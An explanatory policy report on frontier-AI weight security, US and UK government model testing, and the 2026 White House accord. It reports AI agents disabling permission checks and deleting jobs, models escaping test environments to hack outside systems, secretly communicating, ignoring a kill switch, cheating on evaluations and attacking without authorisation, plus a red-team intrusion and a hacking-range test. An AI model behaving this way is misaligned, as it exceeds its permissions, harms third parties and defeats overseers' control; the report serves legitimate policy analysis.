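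In October, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said the agents had not reached weights, source code or customers' conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

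The intrusion is weak evidence about the defences around the weights, because the agents got into a different part of the company. It is better evidence of how much effort an attack takes, since a startup's agents got inside in half a day. A state could keep trying for much longer and use whatever it learned from staff messages to choose its next target.

### Whether anyone has stolen a leading closed model

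Nobody has publicly documented a theft of a leading closed model's weights. ynet notes that the Financial Times offered no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models.

The absence of reported thefts is decent evidence that no leading closed model has leaked to the general public, but poor evidence that no government has stolen one. A hacktivist who stole Claude would probably publish it, and a criminal would try to sell it, so the public would hear about most such thefts. An intelligence service would keep the theft secret. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 90% of thefts by hacktivists become public within a year but only 10% of thefts by states do. A year without reports would then reduce the odds that a hacktivist has stolen a model by 90%, but reduce the odds that a state has by only 10%.

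The absence of known thefts would be stronger evidence of security if companies could be sure of noticing a theft. Anthropic's Risk Report describes an employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to check. Copying a file leaves nothing missing, so Anthropic might never have noticed a theft that was equally unmonitored.

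A second failure lasted longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons work did not run on about 133 million exchanges with contractors who rate its models' answers. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later reviewed the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. The failure shows that even a company that monitors itself closely can have a gap in its safeguards for eleven months without knowing, although this gap was not in weight security.

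Companies may also not disclose the security problems they find. OpenAI told its staff and board about the 2023 intrusion into its forum but did not tell the public, who learned of it from the New York Times in July 2024. OpenAI had reasoned that the hacker was a private individual and had taken no customer data. Anthropic disclosed its failures voluntarily, which makes its record look worse than that of a company that publishes less.

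### Whether protecting weights still matters

The main objection to spending heavily on weight security is that a rival can get most of the benefit by distilling a model, without stealing its weights. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic published its own account of misuse, which also names DeepSeek and Moonshot, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. WDBO reports that one illicit distillation campaign reached Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable or Mythos class.

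Anyone can download a model that is nearly as good as the best closed models. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. On this view, a company that accepts years of slower research to reach SL4 would be protecting a lead that lasts only about three months.

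The objection is reasonable, but the three-month figure comes from a set of general benchmarks, and the gap varies by ability. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. Some researchers think it is smaller. OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race* reports that a model from Zhipu can match the latest American models at finding security bugs, though it lags in other tasks. The estimates may differ because finding a bug is only part of an attack.

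Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) reports that an unnamed US official said Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the second view is right, much of the narrowing would remain even if distillation stopped or model weights were perfectly secure.

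But distillation is getting harder, at least from Anthropic. A rival learns most from the steps a model writes on the way to an answer, so Anthropic gives customers summaries of those steps. For Fable 5, its most capable general-release model at the time, it also had a smaller model paraphrase the comments that Fable 5 writes between actions. When Anthropic trained other models on the altered transcripts, they gained clearly less in coding and hacking, while the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust". If they improve, a rival who can no longer learn enough from the outputs will have more reason to try to steal the weights, as Anthropic expects.

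A few months can matter for defence as well. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to software makers and other defenders before any wider release so they could find and fix flaws first. A state that stole the model at the start of that period could exploit the same flaws before anyone fixed them. If it had to wait three months for an open-weight equivalent, defenders would have had time to patch their systems. The delay helps less where organisations patch slowly, but it still helps.

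Stealing weights can also defeat limits on access. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale and offered Mythos 5 by invitation, but the two had the same weights and differed in the filters around them. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5's as well. On this point rud.is partly agrees with the objection, arguing that equally capable open-weight models were already free to download.

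The strongest reason to protect weights is that the best models may not be for sale. The August Risk Report disclosed a model that Anthropic calls Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it has no plans to release the model. Outsiders can't query an unreleased model, so they can't distil it. Raschka's estimate leaves out such models because it compares open-weight models only with closed ones that the public can use.

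The size of the unreleased models' lead is less certain. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only about a month's progress ahead on Anthropic's general index. On a test of diagnosing problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, it was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A state that wanted to speed up its own AI research would probably care more about the second result. Anthropic has since paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, so the gap between its unreleased and released models may grow.

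The case for strict weight security is therefore much stronger for unreleased models that help build their successors than for models that have been on sale for half a year. Theft may be a rival's only quick way to get such an unreleased model, and the company loses few sales by restricting access to it. Once a model has been on sale for half a year, an open-weight equivalent probably exists, so SL4 would protect little. OpenAI and Anthropic could concentrate their strictest measures on the unreleased models, as Anthropic has begun to do with its restricted clusters, without waiting until they can protect every model equally.

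## Government testing of models for national security risks

A company must know what a model can do before deciding how closely to guard it, and since 2024 the US government has done some of the testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests models under voluntary agreements with individual developers. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a second voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities.

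### The agreements with CAISI

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first testing agreements with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates them to August 2024. By the end of that year, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

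Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, officials had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the administration's AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary's instructions. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, roughly two a month since the first agreements. Some were of unreleased leading models. NIST did not name the models or give the results.

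Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. This lets CAISI find out what a model would do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards or stolen its weights. When a model with safeguards refuses a dangerous request, the tester learns only that the safeguards worked that time. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

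CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test a model whose weights are public. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability.

Tests can understate a model's abilities. AISI found that how capable a model appears depends on how much computing power testers allow, so a low limit may hide what a patient attacker could achieve. Tests can also overstate abilities when models cheat, which AISI has found them doing in all its hacking evaluations.

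CAISI cannot block a release, whatever it finds. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the benefits of the agreements, so a company that gets a bad result can fix the model, delay it or release it anyway. The agreements improve on the 2023 White House commitments in one way, since companies no longer choose all their own testers. But NIST describes only tests of what models can do, and CAISI does not appear to inspect how a company guards its weights.

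### What Trump ordered in June 2026

The Trump administration had consistently resisted proposals it thought might hold back AI innovation. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* attributes the administration's change of course to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, including Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a draft order Trump abandoned in May would have given the government 90 days of access to each new model. An early, unsigned draft would reportedly have made the review mandatory.

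Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects sensitive government systems and spies on foreign communications, decides which models cross the threshold. The director consults other officials, but CAISI has no formal part in the decision. Because the threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

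The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model they are still developing is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. They can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early to strengthen their defences.

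The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to those partners. Some news reports, including CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, instead describe a review before public release. The order's timing would cover a limited release like that of Claude Mythos Preview, which the 2023 testing promise arguably did not cover.

Government access also creates another place where a spy could steal a model. The order makes access subject to "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, the same vague adjective that weakened the 2023 promise about weights. It doesn't specify whether officials receive a copy of the weights, which would be much riskier, or only send requests to the company's servers.

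Nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. This disclaimer protects companies less than it seems to, because a later section preserves agencies' existing powers. Later in June, the government used its export-control powers against two Anthropic models.

Developers also get few rights under the order. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes that officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate" and have no deadline for replying. A developer can do little to contest a decision that rests on classified evidence, though the decision itself doesn't oblige the developer to do anything.

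### The unpublished August framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and briefed companies at the White House three days later. Shortly before the meeting, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. As of 10 September, the White House had not published the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed people familiar with it.

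Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cite three people who said the White House's vetting plan would cover top closed models and exempt open-weight ones. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, adds that a covered model must have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks. Her source said officials had not clearly defined either term.

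Officials reportedly want to receive models as close to launch as possible. This makes the results more relevant to the finished product, but by then the company may have used the model internally for months, and someone may already have stolen the weights. Thirty days is enough time to add filters or restrict which customers get access, but probably not to retrain a large model. If reviewers found a problem in the weights themselves, the company might have to choose between a long delay and releasing the model anyway.

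During the review, models will reportedly stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and the company's employees will have limited access to the models. Nolan reads this as suggesting that a company couldn't freely use its own model while officials examined it. The limit might instead apply only to the test environment, while employees keep working with another copy.

If Nolan is right, the rule would improve weight security somewhat, because fewer people would have access to the model for a month. It would also cover internal use, which the 2023 commitments largely omitted. But a company would lose its best research tool for that month, which would give it a reason to submit the model late or not at all.

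### Harm that is hard to undo

The 2023 White House list of dangers included bias and discrimination alongside weapons and hacking, but the newer testing schemes concentrate on national security, partly because some of the possible harm is severe and permanent. Nobody can recall a pathogen once it has spread, whereas a company can correct a model that treats job applicants unfairly, and a court can compensate some of the applicants.

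The evidence on biology and chemistry is worrying but incomplete. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on tests of more than 30 models and found that models far surpassed PhD-level experts in aspects of both subjects, as summarised in MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). All the models tested were also vulnerable to jailbreaks. But making a weapon takes materials and laboratory skill as well as knowledge, and Anthropic's long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results.

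Organisations can often repair a hacked system, so permanent harm would be a better argument for testing biology than for testing hacking. The 2026 order covers only hacking, probably because Mythos had just made that danger visible and because hacking is easier to test. An evaluator can safely let a model attack a simulated network, but can't let anyone make a real pathogen to see whether the model's advice works.

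### The UK test on a hardened network

The clearest evidence about models' hacking ability comes from a test that AISI published on 1 December 2026. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and expected no model released in 2026 to defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The company keeps its corporate, management and research systems in separate groups and protects them with measures such as encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated computer for administrators. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security.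 Unlike in earlier tests, AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

Each model started with a computer on the network but no login details. It had to take control of the Windows systems in the research group by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave it this goal and no further guidance.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
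| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports these counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and notes that an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably defeat this network. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. The results also fit OpenAI's assessments. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for hacking but could not rule out, based on early evidence, that Astra was "Critical".

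It is less certain how far the result applies to real companies. AISI's automated protection could block some attacks, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. Some Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation, including Credential Guard, which helps keep login secrets safe. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations use.

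AISI also made the task easier by mistakenly misconfiguring a router. This let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into its outward-facing computers. AISI compares this to starting after an initial break-in. The test is therefore good evidence of what the models can do inside a network, but much weaker evidence of whether they can get in.

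AISI also turned off the models' safeguards, so its results may not show what ordinary customers could do. But someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards too. The median cost of $168 is well below the $1,000 that RAND allowed for an amateur operation, though a thief would also need suitable computers to run the model.

The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help. His caution seems about right despite the 100% success rate, because the test had no defenders.

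### The encryption warning

On 2 December 2026, the day after AISI's announcement, the NSA urged operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to stronger encryption. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, says that leading AI companies had privately told the government about unknown weaknesses in current encryption. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published that week, but would not name the companies.

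The NSA called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat". In a joint statement with two other government bodies, it also said that the AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption now in use. The threat can be significant before it is immediate because, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains, intelligence agencies collect encrypted data that they can't yet read and store it until they can. Better encryption protects future messages, but not copies that a spy already has. A file that must stay secret for 20 years is therefore already at risk if a way to decrypt it will exist in ten.

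The warning is weaker evidence than the range test, because the public can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. It is still a reason for companies to have a confidential way to reach the government, since publishing such a weakness before anyone has fixed it could help attackers. The companies appear to have come forward voluntarily, and there are no reports that a government test found the weaknesses.

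If a model can find a weakness in encryption, someone who steals its weights may be able to use them to find it too, which is also a reason to protect the weights. Philip Reiner, who heads the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, responded to the warning by urging AI companies to secure their models as national security assets.

### What governments can add

Theft by foreign states is one of the order's stated concerns, and companies can't stop the most capable states alone. But the order's section on frontier models doesn't require companies to improve the security of their model weights. Testing helps only indirectly, by showing which models a state would most want to steal. A company that learned from the NSA that its model was covered would have good reason to move the model to a more secure system.

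Governments also know things that companies don't. A company can't tell whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons matches a secret design, because it has no right to see the design. It also may not know which unpublished software flaws foreign spies are using. Officials with security clearance can test for both. The case for government testers is strongest on nuclear weapons and weaker on hacking, where private experts know a great deal. AISI relied on a firm of such experts to help build its network, and OpenAI's own early tests suggested that Astra might be Critical.

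Officials began with national security partly because the government already had legal powers it could use there. Trump's order directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, under existing fraud and hacking laws. Export controls can restrict who receives a model. The Defense Department had also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued to overturn the label. Federal agencies have no equally quick way to block a model for discriminating, but that doesn't mean harms outside national security matter less.

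National security is also a narrow enough aim for both administrations to accept. Trump revoked Biden's order, which imposed binding duties, but his officials kept the testing agreements and signed new ones with three more companies. A broader programme that covered bias might not have survived. Testing for weapons and hacking also fits Trump's stated aim of competing with China. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe that aim as one of two goals behind the framework, along with controlling security risks.

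### The objections to a secret, voluntary scheme

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, objects that a rulebook meant to protect the public can't work if only technology companies know what is in it. The government has a reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models to do well or badly on them. But this doesn't justify hiding who reviews a model, how a company can respond and what happens after a bad result. AISI published the design of its network, the results for each model and its own mistake, so a government can tell the public a lot about such tests.

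Smaller companies worry that the scheme will favour large ones. Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and companies that didn't attend have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. Customers may also come to prefer models they think the government has approved. But companies outside the scheme avoid a review of up to a month, so the scheme's overall effect on competition isn't obvious.

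The choice of trusted partners carries a clearer risk of favouritism. Officials help decide which companies get a powerful model first, and those companies can find and fix their own flaws before others can. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that an administration could use this influence against companies it is in conflict with. The administration's dispute with Anthropic makes his warning plausible.

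The order covers only hacking, so it leaves out biological and chemical weapons as well as social harms. CAISI's agreements cover national security more broadly, so the government can still test for weapons risks, but the NSA's decision won't take those risks into account. The order's benchmark also measures only what a model can do, so two equally skilled hacking models would fall under the same rule even if only one of them attacked without permission. AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models.

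Government tests can create risks of their own. In one July evaluation, AISI gave models internet access and turned off key safeguards, and the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI ran the later Zero Energy test without internet access. Companies and governments both need precautions like this when they test models without safeguards.

The exemption for open-weight models is hard to defend on security grounds, because only their release is irreversible. AISI found in 2026 that two leading Chinese open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

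Chinese developers would probably not have joined a voluntary American review anyway, and CAISI can download their models after release. The exemption therefore matters most for American open-weight models, which officials could have tested while the weights could still be kept private. Testing closed models partly makes up for the exemption by giving defenders several months' warning of what open models may soon be able to do.

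The administration argues against stricter rules on the grounds that heavy regulation would slow American companies and help China overtake them. In support of the voluntary approach, five leading developers have agreed to testing without any new law, and their agreements are flexible enough to change as models do. Congress might have taken years to produce a system that worked as well. These are good reasons to have started with a voluntary scheme, but they don't justify keeping the terms secret, and it remains unclear what officials will do if an important developer refuses testing.

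Companies may also have less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests. 高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that in late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners, with officials approving access case by case. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls this a system of soft compliance, in which a company can't really refuse once the White House sees a security risk. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, calls it a "de facto licensing regime".

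If Ji and Thierer are right, officials can hold up a release under the scheme, as they could under mandatory review, but without the published criteria or right of appeal that a law could provide. Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain how it judges models and to work with Congress on open federal rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the testing where the public can question it.

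## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The voluntary accord covers how companies should control frontier models. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes a two-page document with the signatures on one page. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* puts the text at 308 words.

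Some signatories had just asked for more than the accord contains. In mid-September, Amodei called for slower development until safeguards caught up, and for regulation of every American frontier company, with outside audits and evaluators working permanently inside the companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and committed to such evaluators, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. The accord includes audits, but not a slowdown or permanent evaluators.

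### Four layers of control

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company should have four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
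2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

This is a sensible design, because the people who build a control often miss its faults, and managers find it harder to bury a problem that the board knows about. But the internal team and the auditor both check whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A company could install an alarm that catches only clumsy misbehaviour and still pass its audit because the alarm works as designed. Wheeler (2026) similarly objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies can still define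 the scope and scale of their own oversight. Companies also choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

The board committee will also be more independent at some companies than at others. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee its controls.

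It is debatable whether the companies promised to adopt the four layers. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official who worked on binding national security agreements with companies, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt them, and that the word "will" appears only where the companies agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. But the accord ends with the firmer statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The fairest reading is probably that the companies did promise the four layers, but without a deadline or any detail.

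### No mention of model weights

The accord contains nothing about protecting model weights and doesn't mention theft, spies or insider threats. It uses the word "cybersecurity" only to name an area in which companies should monitor their models. If a criminal gang stole the weights of Claude or GPT-6 Astra, the developer would not have broken the accord. The line about hacking would, however, cover a model that broke into another system to copy its own weights there.

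The auditors therefore have no duty to examine who can access the weights or how fast data can leave the servers, although a company could ask them to.

Five of the six signatories, all except xAI, had also signed the 2023 commitments, which included limits on access to unreleased weights. Those commitments formally still stand, but the new accord's omission of weight protection is strange because the models are worth far more to a thief than they were in 2023. The most likely explanation is that the incidents that worried the public in the summer of 2026 involved models getting out of their test environments.

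### The summer's testing incidents

OpenAI disclosed the best-known incident in July. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and some unreleased models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. In August, it emerged that the models had been secretly communicating with each other. About a week before the accord, OpenAI paused testing again after an agent failed to respond to a "kill switch".

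OpenAI may have had some warning of the break-in. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that the company ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months earlier. In emails seen by the newspaper, executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without proper security checks.

Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a test in which a model reached beyond its environment. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) says Google has disclosed incidents too, and cites an Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI were investigating tens of thousands more. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the incidents caused harm or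 involved another organisation's systems.

All this happened during testing, which the 2023 commitments treated as a safeguard. A company could have kept its 2023 promises about testing and still have let a model attack someone else's computers. The accord's line about hacking fills this gap, at least on paper, because the controls should apply during training as well as after release.

The incidents are weak evidence about weight security, because developers commonly run the model on one set of servers and give it tools in a separate test environment. An agent can escape from that environment while its weights stay on the original servers.

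### What changed from 2023

| | 2023 commitments | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Seven at first, sixteen in the end | Six |
| Model weights | Limited access, insider threat programme, secure storage | Not mentioned |
| Testing and monitoring | Red-teaming before major public releases | Monitoring during training and deployment |
| Outside check | Independent experts help with red-teaming | Independent auditor, chosen by the company |
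| Role of the board | None | Independent committee |
| Publication | Public reports on models' abilities and limits | None required |
| Penalty | None | None |

The auditor and the board committee are substantive additions, because the Biden-era list left nobody responsible for checking compliance. Under the accord, two groups inside the company and one outside it should be checking. The accord also covers models before release, and it may also cover models that a company never releases, depending on whether "deployment" includes internal use.

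Outsiders may learn less from the accord than from the earlier commitments. Wang and colleagues could score the 2023 signatories only because the companies had published some evidence. The new auditors report to the board, and neither the auditors nor the board has to publish anything. An audit could find serious failures without customers or the government hearing about them.

Fewer companies also signed the accord than the July 2023 commitments. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed in 2023.

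AI Central argues that every signatory already had all four layers. This is broadly true of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had internal safety staff, outside evaluations and some board oversight. For them the accord mostly puts existing practices in writing, though that would still make the practices harder to drop quietly.

### Enforcing a broken promise as deception

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it has no enforcement mechanism of its own. The most plausible enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which can act against companies that deceive the public. A promise that a company makes to win customers' trust and then breaks may count as deception.

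The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. The agency has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably. The claim or omission must also be material, meaning likely to affect what customers chose or did. The FTC doesn't need to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

In 2020, for example, the FTC accused the video service Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could have let it access customers' meetings. An expert could check that claim against how the system worked. Zoom settled and agreed to run a security programme.

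The accord is harder for the FTC to use because little in it is that specific. If a signatory never hired an auditor, the FTC could easily prove it, but the company could reply that it had only said companies "should" have one, or that it was still looking, since there is no deadline. The FTC's best answer to the first defence would be the closing sentence about being "committed". If the company had controls and they failed, the FTC would have to show that they weren't "robust", a word that a court might dismiss as a boast with no definite meaning. The strongest case would be against a company that told customers its controls worked even though its auditor had privately reported that they didn't.

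The FTC could probably show that the accord was meant to influence customers, because one of the accord's stated aims is to build their trust. A bank deciding whether to let an AI agent into its systems would also care whether the developer's agents had broken into anyone else's.

The accord contains no promise about theft of weights, so the FTC would have to rely on companies' own statements, such as xAI's claim that its security can stop a motivated non-state thief. That claim is more specific than anything in the accord, but the people most at risk from a stolen model might never have been xAI's customers or read the claim, so the FTC could struggle to show that it was material. The agency can also act against "unfair" practices without any promise, but it would then have to show that weak security was likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they couldn't reasonably avoid and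 that outweighed any benefits.

Even a successful case might not lead to a fine. For a first deception of this kind, the FTC usually obtains an order on the company's future conduct and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order on privacy. An order could therefore turn a vague promise into a binding requirement, but the threat of a case gives companies a reason to make future promises vaguer.

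Whether this FTC would bring such a case is uncertain. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI but, as Duball notes, left out the FTC. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the companies' safety campaign as a way to keep out competitors. Yet on 30 September, the day after the signing, the FTC disclosed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. AI Central reports that it had been under way for weeks and concerns how the companies contained their agents and what they disclosed about the incidents. The agency plans to compel testimony from executives and from METR, which examined several of the incidents. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the investigation as an inquiry into possible unfair or deceptive practices.

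Private parties can also sue over some failures even when a company has broken no promise. A class action filed on the day of the accord alleges that the Hugging Face break-in violated California's computer fraud law, and argues that OpenAI cannot use the agents' autonomy as a defence.

### The case for self-policing, and its critics

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) praises the accord as flexible because companies can change their controls as models change and pick an expert auditor without waiting for the government to license one. Audits may also find faults before anyone gets hurt. If something goes wrong, Cato expects the public and the courts to be able to tell recklessness from an honest accident. A court might do this by demanding the audit reports, but the public can't unless companies publish them.

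Cato's doubts are mostly about the government's role. The accord doesn't establish who decides whether controls are "robust", whether a good audit protects a company from legal action, or what sanctions a company could face. Cato worries that officials could punish a company with little justification, perhaps through export controls, as they had already done to Anthropic. Cato also points out that a new frontier company could decline to sign. Courts might come to treat the four layers as standard practice for everyone, but that would take time, and smaller companies had no say in writing them.

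AI Central extends the worry about smaller companies to possible legislation. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify" the layers into law. If Congress did so, it would adopt rules that the largest companies had helped to write and could already meet.

Other critics think the accord demands too little. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies could define safety for themselves and that a breach had no consequences. Luiza Jarovsky, who works on AI governance, noted that the accord defines neither "alignment" nor "robust internal controls".

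Martin's main objection is that the accord does not change companies' commercial incentives. A company will move money, staff and computing power from capability to safety only if the next dollar spent on safety earns as much as one spent on capability, or if failures cost more than falling behind. Companies losing billions of dollars a year are also under pressure to keep selling better models. Martin seems right about the accord itself, though lawsuits and the FTC investigation may raise the cost of failure.

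House Speaker Mike Johnson defended waiting by saying that advances in the technology had made the proposals in an earlier congressional report obsolete. That is a good argument against writing detailed technical rules into law, but a weaker one against requiring an outside audit and a board committee, which wouldn't become outdated when a new model came out.

### Since the signing

No signatory appears to have publicly named an auditor under the accord. The White House has set up a Super Intelligence Task Force, with Ferguson as a vice chair, to consider how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. It first met in the last week of October, according to Baker Botts.

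The companies' promise to meet may matter most for weight security. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both treat protecting weights against states as a job for the whole industry, and regular meetings would give six of the leading developers a chance to work on it together. Competition law could hinder this because it restricts what rivals may agree on, but Martin thinks Trump's signature could plausibly be read as a signal that the government would not object.

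Such meetings have not publicly produced a common standard for protecting weights. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should stop treating the companies' security as a private business decision and take responsibility for it as a matter of national security.

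## The export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

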